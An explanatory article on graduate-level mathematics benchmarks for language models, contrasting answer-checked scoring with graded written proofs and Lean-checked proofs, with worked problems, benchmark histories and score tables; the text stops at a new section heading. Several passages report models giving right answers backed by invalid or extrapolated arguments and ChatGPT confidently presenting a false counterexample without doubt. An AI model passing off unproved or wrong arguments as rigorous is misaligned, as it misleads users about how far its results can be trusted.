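# Graduate-level proof benchmarks and the gap between right answers and valid proofs in language models

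## Answers, written proofs and machine-checked proofs

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one fragment at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, often with a reward for correct final answers, to write out a long stretch of working before it replies. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring. In mathematics, an answer-checked benchmark compares only the model's final answer, such as a number or a formula, with a stored one, while a proof-based benchmark grades the whole argument for a stated claim. In 2025, models that scored near the top on answer-checked benchmarks scored far lower on proof-based ones. How much of that gap remains varies by model, test and month.

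A proof is an argument that starts from definitions, stated assumptions and established results, and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from what came before. A single incorrect step can make the proof invalid, even if the conclusion is true.

Graduate-level problems draw on the mathematics in graduate textbooks and in the qualifying exams that many universities require doctoral students to pass before starting a dissertation. They assume far more knowledge than school contests do, but unlike research problems, they already have known solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical problem about a smooth complex projective curve of genus one, which as a surface is shaped like a doughnut, and a point p on it. The solver must prove that the curve has a rational function f whose only pole is at p and has order 2, meaning that f blows up there like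 1/t², where t is a local coordinate that is zero at p. The solver must also prove that there is a rational function g whose only pole is at p and has order 3, and then that the curve is isomorphic to a smooth cubic curve in the projective plane.

The usual proof uses the Riemann–Roch theorem, by which the functions with a pole of order at most n at p, and no other poles, form a space of dimension n. This gives f and g. The seven functions 1, f, g, f², fg, f³ and g² all lie in the space for n = 6, which has dimension 6, so they are linearly dependent, and the relation between them is the cubic equation. A fair amount remains to be checked, including that the cubic is smooth. The finished proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key.

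### A problem whose answer is 1

Some proof problems do end in an answer. One of them, from the undergraduate part of AdvancedMathBench, concerns sequences of complex numbers …, x₋₁, x₀, x₁, … that are infinite in both directions and whose entries have squared absolute values with a finite sum. These sequences form the space ℓ²(ℤ), and the length of a sequence is the square root of that sum. An operator T here is a linear map from the space to itself, and its norm ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any sequence. The shift operator A moves every entry one place to the right without changing the sequence's length, so ‖A‖ = 1.

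A compact operator is a limit in norm of finite-rank operators, meaning operators whose outputs span only finitely many dimensions. The task is to find the distance from A to the compact operators, which is the greatest lower bound of ‖A − B‖ over all compact operators B.

The distance is 1. It is at most 1 because the zero operator is compact and ‖A − 0‖ = 1. The proof must still show that ‖A − B‖ ≥ 1 for every compact operator B.

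Let eₙ be the sequence with a 1 in position n and zeros elsewhere. If F has finite rank, then Feₙ is a combination of finitely many fixed vectors, and the coefficients are, up to complex conjugation, the nth entries of certain fixed sequences in ℓ²(ℤ). Those entries shrink to zero as n grows, because their squares have a finite sum, so ‖Feₙ‖ tends to zero. A compact B lies within any chosen ε of some such F, so ‖Beₙ‖ is at most ε + ‖Feₙ‖, and it tends to zero as well. The shift, meanwhile, turns eₙ into eₙ₊₁, which still has length 1. Therefore

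‖A − B‖ ≥ ‖Aeₙ − Beₙ‖ ≥ 1 − ‖Beₙ‖,

and the right-hand side tends to 1. No compact operator comes closer than that.

One can also get the right answer by arguing invalidly that the shift is not compact, so its best compact approximation is zero, and the distance therefore equals the norm, which is 1. This argument relies on the false rule that zero is the best compact approximation to any non-compact operator. Let P be the operator that keeps the entry in position 0 and erases the rest. The identity plus P is not compact and has norm 2, so the rule would give a distance of 2. But subtracting P, which is compact, leaves the identity, whose norm is 1, so the distance is at most 1.

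### Matching the final answer

An answer check on the shift problem accepts a bare "1". It accepts the false argument too, since it never looks at the argument.

Grading only the final answer is attractive because it is cheap. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had models put the final answer inside a box command, and a short program compared it with the stored answer. The program's rules ignored harmless differences, such as 0.5 versus 1/2, spacing, and the order of a polynomial's factors. Such rules become less reliable as answers grow more complicated. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), who run the evaluation platform MathArena, report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that their symbolic parser became increasingly brittle, and in August 2026 they switched to a language model for the comparison. Its verdicts matched the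 correct label for 99.65% of all earlier responses to one of their benchmarks. Deciding whether two formulas are equal is now nearly a solved problem. New questions are also cheap to produce. A monthly edition of that benchmark, which takes its questions from new research papers, requires about $100 in model calls and a day of human review.

Checking only a solution's final answer can miss flaws anywhere in its reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, when they trained a model to recognise correct solutions. They labelled each training solution by its final answer alone, and noted that some of the solutions labelled correct had reached the answer through flawed reasoning.

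The method also limits which problems a benchmark can pose. Each problem needs a single short answer, which excludes the genus-one curve and most of what a graduate student has to prove. The answer also has to be hard to guess, unlike "1". Kong and colleagues excluded true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions from their benchmark for this reason.

### Grading the written proof

A written proof is in ordinary mathematical language, and somebody has to read it. Its advantage is that the problem can be anything that can be stated clearly in words, from any branch of mathematics, whether or not the answer is a number.

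Grading written proofs takes considerable expert work. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) recruited 13 judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it, and produced 5,062 graded proofs in four weeks. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of these and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so 90.4% agreement implies an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them.

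Roughly 84% of those problems were at high-school olympiad level. Graduate material needs graders who know the field, and there are fewer of them. Kong and colleagues used experts with PhD-level training, then trained a language model on about 2,000 of the experts' annotations so that it could grade at scale. The model grades each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. A language model that grades another model's proofs, called an LLM judge, costs far less than a mathematician but makes its own errors.

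Even careful graders can disagree about how much a written proof may take for granted. On the shift problem, one grader might want to see why ‖Beₙ‖ tends to zero, while another might accept it as a textbook fact. As a rule of thumb, Kong and colleagues tell the models that they may use a result without proof if it is famous enough to have a Wikipedia page or something similar. This convention is sensible, but a different one would give somewhat different scores.

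### Running a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language, step by step, against fixed logical rules. The result is a machine-checked proof, or formal proof. Most of the benchmarks that work this way use Lean. Here is how one might state the shift problem in it:

```lean
import Mathlib

abbrev TwoSided : Type := lp (fun _ : ℤ => ℂ) 2

theorem shift_distance (A : TwoSided →L[ℂ] TwoSided)
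    (hA : ∀ (x : TwoSided) (m : ℤ), A x m = x (m - 1)) :
    Metric.infDist A {B : TwoSided →L[ℂ] TwoSided | IsCompactOperator B} = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The "abbrev" line names the space of two-sided sequences, and the 2 at its end is the 2 in ℓ²(ℤ). The theorem concerns an operator A, and its one hypothesis, hA, is that A moves every entry one place to the right. The conclusion, which starts at "Metric.infDist", is that the distance from A to the set of compact operators equals 1. The statement includes this answer, so a model gets no credit for finding it and only has to supply the proof.

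The keyword "sorry" is a placeholder that makes Lean accept a claim without a proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and Lean records every theorem that depends on the gap. Lean users often leave sorrys as reminders of what they have yet to prove. *SorryDB* (2026) collects them from public projects, including a half-finished proof of the intermediate value theorem from a teaching game. Benchmarks use sorrys as exercises. In *Construction-Verification* (2026), a set of applied-mathematics problems in Lean, the task is to replace every sorry with valid code. This code consists largely of tactics, commands that carry out a step of the argument. For instance, the tactic linarith proves linear inequalities automatically.

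The command `import Mathlib` loads a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have built in Lean. In an example from *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025), Lean itself defines the natural numbers, while Mathlib defines prime numbers and contains the theorem that 2 is prime. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, has checked every proof in the library and checks each new proof the same way.

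According to Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, the kernel certifies only that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses as typed. A human reader has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the claim its author had in mind. If the code above had a 1 in place of the 2, the theorem would concern a different space of sequences, and Lean would check a proof of it in the same way. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the original is called a misformalization. Lean can also be stricter than a mathematician. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, object that a minor slip can cause a proof assistant to reject an otherwise valid proof.

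Lean checks a finished proof without human labour, but people have to write the statements, and running the models takes time and money. For *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), six people with long experience of Lean wrote 200 statements at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, and at least one other person reviewed each. Running a model on one problem cost between $0.05 and $1.34 and often took more than an hour.

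Fewer problems are suitable for machine-checked proofs than for written ones, because Mathlib has to contain the relevant definitions. Ravi and colleagues included only problems that could be both stated and proved with the current library. Mathlib covers some subjects thinly. Coretto found only one module on statistics in a version from February 2026. The library grows quickly, so any list of its gaps soon goes out of date.

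### From word problems to graduate textbooks

Answer-checked benchmarks became dominant when models could barely do arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in March 2021. The models they tested solved 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems. On a small sample, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist got 90%. Extrapolating from how accuracy rose with model size, the researchers estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would have to come from new algorithms.

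GSM8K followed in October of the same year. Cobbe and colleagues commissioned 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school student could solve in two to eight steps. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party, and the solver must work out how many sodas are left after some guests drink three each, others four, and so on. By 2025, Petrov and colleagues described both benchmarks as effectively solved.

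Work on advanced proofs began almost as early, but researchers could not yet expect models to write whole proofs well. *NaturalProofs* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gathered about 32,000 theorems with their proofs from ProofWiki (an online compendium), a collaborative textbook of algebraic geometry and two ordinary textbooks. Given a theorem, a model had to pick out which earlier theorems and definitions its proof cites. Mathematicians do this as part of their work, and it is easy to score, but a model can find every citation without having an argument that connects them. A follow-up, *NaturalProver* (2022), had models generate the proofs themselves, with the relevant background theorems and definitions supplied.

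*Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of a language model at graduate level. It introduced GHOSTS, a set of 709 prompts that includes exercises from standard textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability. Mathematicians rated ChatGPT's output by hand from 1 to 5, producing 1,636 ratings over several hundred hours of work.

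One exercise was to prove that if two sets A and B in a topological vector space are compact, then so is A + B, the set of all sums of a point of A and a point of B. (In the plane, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary.) ChatGPT replied that the statement was wrong and offered a counterexample, a horizontal segment and a vertical one whose sum is a filled square. The reply has the form of a disproof, with a specific example and correct notation, but the square is compact, which a student learns in a first course on the subject. Frieder and colleagues found that ChatGPT almost never expressed doubt, even when it was completely wrong. ChatGPT averaged 3.20, below their pass mark of 3.5. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a subset of 170 prompts but still failed on olympiad problems and on one of the two chapters of graduate functional analysis.

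In spring 2025, when reasoning models were matching top contestants on competitions that require only a numerical answer, Petrov and colleagues gave eleven of them the six proof problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best scored about 30%, and most scored below 5%. The gap between answers and proofs has since narrowed, but unevenly. By 29 October 2026, four systems had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), the current version of the benchmark that Ravi and colleagues built. Dekoninck and colleagues report a best score of 47.2% from the same autumn on MathArena's Lean problems, which come from recent research papers.

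## What a correct final answer shows about the reasoning behind it

When a model answers a problem correctly, the argument it wrote may or may not be a valid proof. The probability that it is one, P(valid | right), links answer accuracy to proof accuracy. If a problem has a definite answer, a valid proof always ends in that answer, so

P(valid proof) = P(right answer) × P(valid proof | right answer).

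A model that answers 90% of problems correctly, and gives a valid proof for two-thirds of those answers, has a proof accuracy of 60%. Answer accuracy can never be lower than proof accuracy on the same problems. How much higher it is depends on how often the model gets the answer right with a faulty argument, or with none. Let v be the proof accuracy, and let g be the share of failed proofs that still end in the right answer. Then

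P(valid | right) = v / (v + (1 − v)g).

If a model finds a valid proof for 50% of problems and gets the right answer on 1% of the rest, then 99% of its right answers come with a valid proof. If it gets the right answer on 50% of the rest, only 67% do. A right answer is good evidence of a valid proof only when it is hard to reach any other way. Benchmark designers try to ensure this by choosing problems with answers that nobody would guess blindly. But a model can still find many of these answers without a proof, with methods that mathematicians routinely use to work out what to prove.

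### Right answers without proofs

The first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concerns the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. These points form a triangle with n points along each side, and n different lines must cover them all. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find every possible number of sunny lines for each n ≥ 3.

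The correct answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n. Anyone who works through n = 3 and n = 4, by hand or by computer, gets these three numbers both times and can write them down as the general answer without proving it.

The answer "0, 1 or 3" includes none of the following proof. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the key observation for a human is that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must cover a side of the triangle. The triangle's outline contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n points, which is too few when n exceeds 3. Removing the line that covers a side, along with its points, leaves a smaller triangle covered by n − 1 lines. The number of sunny lines stays the same because the removed line isn't sunny. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, which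 takes a short check, and reversing it gives examples for larger n.

Computed values can sometimes be part of a proof. One problem in *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a set of research-level problems, is to find a closed formula for the number of stable graphs of genus g with three edges. (Stable graphs are combinatorial objects from algebraic geometry.) One model derived a formula that involves a long sum, computed some values, and submitted a closed formula made up of six cubic polynomials, one for each remainder of g on division by 6. A cubic has four coefficients, so four values for each remainder would determine the whole formula, provided the solver has first proved that it must take this form. Without that proof, the solver is extrapolating. The benchmark also includes a question about the number of graphs at g = 10,000 and checks only the answer, which a short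 program can compute from the long sum without a closed formula.

Numerical search works well on problems about inequalities. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, introduced a benchmark of these called IneqMath. One of its problems asks for the smallest constant C such that

xy(y + 4z) + yz(z + 4x) + zx(x + 4y) ≤ C

for all positive x, y and z that add up to 1. A program that tries many triples finds a largest value near 0.5556, which is easy to recognise as 5/9. A solver can also skip the search and assume that the maximum occurs where the three variables are equal. Setting each to 1/3 gives 5/9 at once, and 5/9 is correct.

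That assumption often works in contest problems, but it isn't always true. The left-hand side expands to xy² + yz² + zx² + 12xyz. Without the 12xyz term, it equals 3/27 when the variables are equal, but almost 4/27 when x, y and z are very close to 1/3, 2/3 and 0. Assuming that the maximum occurs at equal variables would then give a wrong answer.

Multiple-choice questions allow a solver to eliminate options. In an example from IneqMath's training set, a, b and c are positive numbers whose product is 1, and the task is to pick the relation between

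(b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c and √a + √b + √c + 3.

The options are ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above". Setting a, b and c to 1 makes both sides equal to 6, which eliminates < and >. Setting a = 4 and b = c = 1/2 makes the left side larger, which eliminates ≤ and =. Only ≥ and "none of the above" remain, and most people would pick ≥, the correct answer.

Harder questions don't necessarily prevent this. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems with checkable answers, but Schmitt and colleagues, citing Epoch AI, argue that a model may still find a shortcut to the answer without fully solving the problem.

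### Grading the proofs behind right answers

Petrov and colleagues had each model attempt every problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. Four judges graded the written solutions without seeing the models' working. All four had been on their country's IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for it. They practised on three problems from the previous year, and for most of the models they did not know which one had written a solution. The judges gave low scores, whereas reasoning models score highly in answer-only contests. Comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show how often a right answer comes with valid reasoning, because the contests pose different problems. The USAMO's problems are also harder, since the AIME, one of the best-known answer-only contests, is a qualifying round for it.

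The Open Proof Corpus removes that difficulty for part of its data. Six models from the first half of 2025 wrote its 5,062 proofs, which cover 1,010 competition problems. The judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. They used the official solution where there was one, and could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. After the first several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues also gave the judges a summary of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, with no verdict. To check whether the summaries influenced the judges, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

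Overall, 43% of the proofs are correct. This figure depends heavily on the choice of problems, since the team aimed for ones that models would solve about half the time. When models reached about 65% on national contests, the team added more problems from international contests.

To compare answers with proofs, the researchers took 112 problems from four answer-only contests held in 2025, including the AIME. They kept only solutions with the right final answer, and had the model try again if its answer was wrong. The judges then graded the arguments. When a valid proof was also required, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%, although the two models had similar final-answer accuracy.

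The paper also reports that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This is almost certainly a share of all its answers, not just the right ones. If only 59.5% of the right answers had come with valid proofs, requiring a proof would have cut o3's accuracy by about 40%, rather than "almost 30%". So o3 answered roughly 85% to 89% of the problems correctly, depending on whether "almost 30%" is a fraction of its accuracy or a number of percentage points. P(valid | right) was between 67% and 70% for o3, and just over 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The formula above gives a g of about two-thirds for o3, which is how often it gave the right answer when it failed to write a valid proof.

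These shares might be slightly too low. Models could retry problems, so one that o3 rarely answers correctly counts as much as one it always answers correctly. The judges also found more incorrect proofs on harder problems. Because the problems are at high-school level, the shares may not carry over to graduate mathematics.

### Step-by-step grading of inequalities

The drop on IneqMath was much larger. Its test set has 200 new problems by olympiad medallists, of which 96 involve finding the best constant in an inequality and 104 involve choosing the right relation. Sheng and colleagues asked 29 models to solve them with "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps".

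Five LLM judges assess each solution, and it counts as fully correct only if it passes all five. One judge compares the final answer with the stored one. The other four each look for a single kind of flaw:

- The toy-case judge looks for general conclusions that rest on a few examples. In an illustration from the paper, a solver evaluates an expression at two points, gets 1 and 2, and concludes that its minimum is 1. The minimum is indeed 1, but two points can't show that.
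- The logical-gap judge looks for missing steps and unsupported claims, such as "a numerical check confirms" with no numbers.
- The approximation judge looks for rounded values that take the place of exact ones, such as 1.414 for √2.
- The calculation judge turns the arithmetic into Python code and runs it.

The table gives the results for five of the models. Its last column is the second column divided by the first, which is the share of right answers whose steps passed every judge.

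| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

The paper highlights Grok 3 mini, whose accuracy fell by 65.5 percentage points when its steps were checked as well as its answers, the largest drop of any model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 34.5 points because it had fewer right answers to begin with. For both models, about 8% of right answers had sound steps, so neither was better than the other by this measure.

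The judges make mistakes, but they probably reject far too few sound solutions to explain a drop this large. Sheng and colleagues compared them with human labels on 80 solutions and reported a recall of 0.97 or 0.98 for each of the four step judges. If recall here means the share of sound solutions that a judge accepts, each judge wrongly rejects 2% or 3% of them, and all four together reject at most about 9%. On this reading, the calculation judge is too lenient, since its precision of 0.68 means that about a third of the solutions it passes contain a miscalculation. The figures could instead describe how well the judges detect flawed solutions, but that seems less likely, because the calculation judge would then have flagged most of the 80 solutions, and it flagged only 6.8% on the test set.

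The judges' rules are a better reason for doubt. The approximation judge must fail any solution that uses a rounded value in a calculation, even to compare two numbers, though most mathematicians would accept 2.236 as accurate enough to show that √5 + 3 is greater than 5. The logical-gap judge fails a solution that names an optimisation method without showing the steps. A reasoning model may have worked through those steps but left them out of its reply, in which case the judge is partly measuring how much working the reply includes.

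Even so, relaxing these two rules would leave most of the drop in place. Only 24.0% of Grok 3 mini's solutions passed the toy-case judge, so even if that had been the only judge of the steps, the model's score would have fallen from 71.5% to 24.0% or less. o1's score would have fallen from 62.5% to at most 34.5%. Inferring a general inequality from a few examples is a mistake by any standard, and the models had been asked for rigorous steps.

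Multiple choice doesn't explain the drop either, because the average drop across all the models was larger on the problems that ask for a constant (42.9 points) than on the multiple-choice relation problems (33.5 points). Some of the right answers on the relation problems must still be lucky, since always choosing the most common relation would score 26%.

Larger models gave more right answers, but their fully correct solutions hardly increased. Longer working helped some models but not others. When the limit rose from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens (word fragments), o1's share of fully correct solutions stayed at 8.0%, while o3's rose to about 31%. The table uses a limit of 10,000 tokens, which is probably why o3 had so few right answers. At that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of the problems correctly, but in a separate experiment on 40 of them, 43% of its solutions were fully correct.

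### Olympiad proofs since 2025

Schmitt and colleagues note that scores on the 2025 USAMO problems rose from below 5% to more than 60% within a few months. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 of 42 points on the IMO, enough for a gold medal, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. About 10% of the human contestants also won gold. Both models solved five of the six problems, including the one about sunny lines, which no publicly available model had solved on MathArena. Epoch AI reports that neither model found even the right answer to the sixth.

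Publicly available models were less consistent. In the Open Proof Corpus, the best model wrote correct proofs for 92.0% of problems from the final round of the Irish olympiad, but for only 18.0% of those from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which the IMO's problems are chosen. Both sets consist of high-school olympiad problems, so whether models could write olympiad proofs in mid-2025 depended on the contest.

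By spring 2026 the best model was close to a perfect score on the USAMO. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports MathArena's first results for the March 2026 contest, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 47%. A jury of three language models graded the proofs, because a model tends to be too generous with its own. The scores are not strictly comparable with those four human judges gave a year earlier, but the change of graders can't explain such a large increase.

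That summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO in a test by Cline (2026), a company that makes a coding agent. The problems were new, and the graders did not know which model had written each proof. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek also reached the gold-medal cutoff of 29 points. MathArena has since retired all its competition benchmarks, because the best models now score too high for the results to be informative and the problems may have entered their training data.

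### The gap in stronger models

High olympiad scores show that the best models' proof accuracy, v, is now close to 100% on these problems. P(valid | right) can't be lower than v, so it must also be close to 100%. Results on other kinds of problem are more mixed.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs in pure logic. Many of the tasks use a formal language small enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program checks every step. The problems require no mathematical knowledge, so a model can't rely on a remembered theorem. Three of the models had similar scores on a 500-problem version of MATH, which grades final answers, but very different scores on one of the basic proof-writing tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on MATH and 35% on the proof task, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and 49%, and Gemini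 2.5 Pro scored 91% and 94%.

The two tests pose different problems, so the scores can't be used to calculate how often any of these models' right answers come with valid reasoning. They do show that a model can do about as well on simple proofs as on contest answers, and that answer scores were almost no help in predicting which model would. Similarly, o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME but was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models. On a harder proof-writing task, it scored 6%, compared with 22% for o3. No model solves the hardest tasks in the set.

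o3 did better than o4-mini here and on IneqMath, but in the Open Proof Corpus it did worse, with about the same number of right answers and fewer valid proofs. P(valid | right) therefore isn't a fixed property of a model. It also depends on the problems, the instructions and what the graders count as a gap.

On research-level problems in 2025, answer scores and proof scores ranked the leading models differently. Each problem in IMProofBench asks for a proof, and most also have smaller follow-up questions with checkable answers. xAI's Grok 4 did best on the follow-up questions, with 52% to GPT-5's 42%, but GPT-5 gave complete solutions to 22% of the main problems and Grok 4 to 19%. Across the problems that had both, follow-up scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the human graders' marks, so they were somewhat useful for predicting proof quality but could not replace reading the proofs.

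Some newer models also indicate which answers they can't support. On MathArena's August 2026 questions, many of which had been open problems, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that it had presented all of them as guesses. Models in 2025 usually gave no such warning. These warnings make a confident answer more trustworthy, but a right answer can also be a guess, and a model can confidently state a result that it hasn't proved. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol led Claude Opus 5.5 by 90.4% to 79.8% on MathArena's answer-checked questions, but Opus 5.5 led by 47.2% to 35.8% on the platform's latest set of Lean proofs, from September. Part of that lead may come from Opus 5.5's skill at writing code, which matters much more in Lean than in a written proof.

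## Graduate-level benchmarks of written proofs and their scores

Olympiad problems require ingenuity but little knowledge, so the near-perfect olympiad scores of 2026 don't show how well models can prove theorems from a graduate course. Four tests published between December 2025 and summer 2026 measure this by grading whole written proofs for problems from textbooks, university courses and qualifying exams. ProverBench (the proof-writing half of AdvancedMathBench) and QEDBench each cover many fields. GTBench covers only graph theory, and the fourth test uses exercises from a single textbook on randomized algorithms.

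### Choosing the problems and the scale

Old exams and textbooks are convenient sources because their problems are at the right level and usually have known solutions. But a model's training data may contain a problem or its solution, which is called contamination. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) took 272 problems from qualifying exams and from books such as Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*. They therefore reworded every problem and had a web-searching model, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, look for solutions to the reworded versions. It found solutions to 88 problems and none for 126. The other 58, including all 19 in graph theory, were too unclear to classify.

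On a scale from 0 to 1, models scored only 0.017 higher on problems with online solutions than on those without, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't rule out contamination, because the problems without online solutions also come from published books and exams, which may be in the training data.

Designers also discard unsuitable problems. Kong and colleagues left out questions with easily guessed answers. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) excludes problems that depend on a drawing, have more than one reasonable interpretation, lack a verified solution, or are too hard or too easy for their level.

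If benchmark designers discard the problems that current models find easy, those models will score low on the rest, however good they are. This kind of filtering by difficulty affected the Open Proof Corpus's overall pass rate.

Experts then have to check the problems and grade the proofs. QEDBench used 48 graders, all with at least PhD-level coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and gave them only problems from fields in which they had published. The graders spent more than 1,000 hours on the work. Where possible, two of them graded independently, and a third settled any disagreement. They gave full credit for any complete proof, even if it used a different method from the reference solution.

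Results also depend on the grading scale. ProverBench has only two grades, accept and reject, while QEDBench has six: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25, while one that is logically complete but has minor gaps in its explanation gets 0.9. A score of 0.9 or higher is a pass. A model that scored 0.75 on every problem would have the same average as one that scored 1 on three-quarters of the problems and 0 on the rest, but their pass rates would be 0% and 75%.

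### ProverBench

ProverBench has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams. One undergraduate problem is to prove that, for two real symmetric positive semidefinite matrices A and B of the same size, AB = 0 if and only if the trace of AB (the sum of its diagonal entries) is 0. A real symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite if xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every real vector x.

If AB = 0, its trace is 0. For the converse, A and B have symmetric square roots R and S, so R² = A and S² = B. The trace of AB equals the trace of (RS)ᵀ(RS), which is the sum of the squares of the entries of RS. If this sum is 0, then RS = 0, so AB = R(RS)S = 0.

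One of the qualifying-exam problems requires much more theory, about tempered distributions, which generalise functions. Each one is a continuous linear rule that assigns a number to every smooth function that decays rapidly along with all its derivatives. In part (a), the solver must prove that any tempered distribution concentrated at the origin is a finite combination of derivatives evaluated there. In part (b), the solver must prove that u is a polynomial if it is a smooth function on ℝⁿ that defines a tempered distribution and satisfies Laplace's equation, Δu = 0. Taking the Fourier transform gives |ξ|²û = 0, so û is concentrated at the origin. By part (a), û is a finite combination of derivatives there, and transforming back gives a polynomial.

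Each model had four attempts at every problem, at the highest reasoning effort and with up to 64,000 output tokens. It was told to write a complete proof rather than an outline, and to admit when it was unsure of a step. It was also told that it would score zero for using results from papers that go beyond school or early bachelor courses, which is an odd rule for a qualifying exam. Famous theorems were still allowed, but a cautious model might have proved more from scratch than a student would need to.

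The table gives the scores of five of the models on the revised benchmark, as percentages.

| Model | Undergraduate | Qualifying exam | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, "xhigh" setting (OpenAI) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 59.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 46.5 | 17.8 | 28.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 20.5 | 2.2 | 18.3 |

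Across all the models tested, scores fell by an average of 17.2 points from the undergraduate problems to the qualifying-exam problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score dropped unusually little, matching Claude Opus 4.8's on the qualifying-exam problems despite a lower undergraduate score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 74.4% on the USAMO proofs in March, more than four times its score on the qualifying exams. The graders were different, but a gap this large suggests that skill at olympiad proofs carries over only partly to graduate material.

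The exact size of the fall is uncertain because there are only 45 qualifying-exam problems. GPT-5.5's score is equivalent to 22 of the 45, and a different selection of 45 similar problems could easily have moved it by 10 points or more. Repeating attempts or averaging over models doesn't remove this uncertainty, since all the models faced the same problems. Chance could just barely explain GPT-5.5's fall of 15.6 points, but the falls of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are too large to be due to chance.

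The grader, a language model that has to accept a proof eight times out of eight, is also imperfect, and its mistakes probably make the best scores too low. On 94 proofs kept out of its training, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones. If v is the true share of valid proofs and f is the share of invalid proofs that the grader wrongly accepts, then

score = 0.794v + f(1 − v).

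If f is 15%, GPT-5.5 gave valid proofs for about 77% of the undergraduate problems and 53% of the qualifying-exam problems. If f is zero, those shares are about 81% and 62%. But f can't be 15% for every model, because gpt-oss-120b would then have scored at least 15% on the qualifying exams, and it scored 2.2%. These are rough estimates based on a small check, but they suggest that GPT-5.5 proved more than its published scores indicate.

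People still widely quote higher scores for GPT-5.5 from the first version of the paper. In the original abstract, which is still on the AI platform Hugging Face, Kong and colleagues report scores of 75.8 and 66.1 on a ProverBench of 296 problems. The revised version has 245 problems, and GPT-5.5's scores on it are 11.3 and 17.2 points lower.

The smaller problem set can't explain all of this. If the team only removed 51 problems, the original set had at least 200 undergraduate problems, and GPT-5.5's first scores were equivalent to solving at least 215 of the 296. Its revised scores are equivalent to solving 151 of the 245, a drop of at least 64. Even if it had solved all 51 removed problems, at least 13 more must have gone from accepted to rejected. The grading, the wording of some problems or the attempts must therefore also have changed. The older figures don't describe the current benchmark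 and aren't comparable with those in the table.

### QEDBench and the differences between fields

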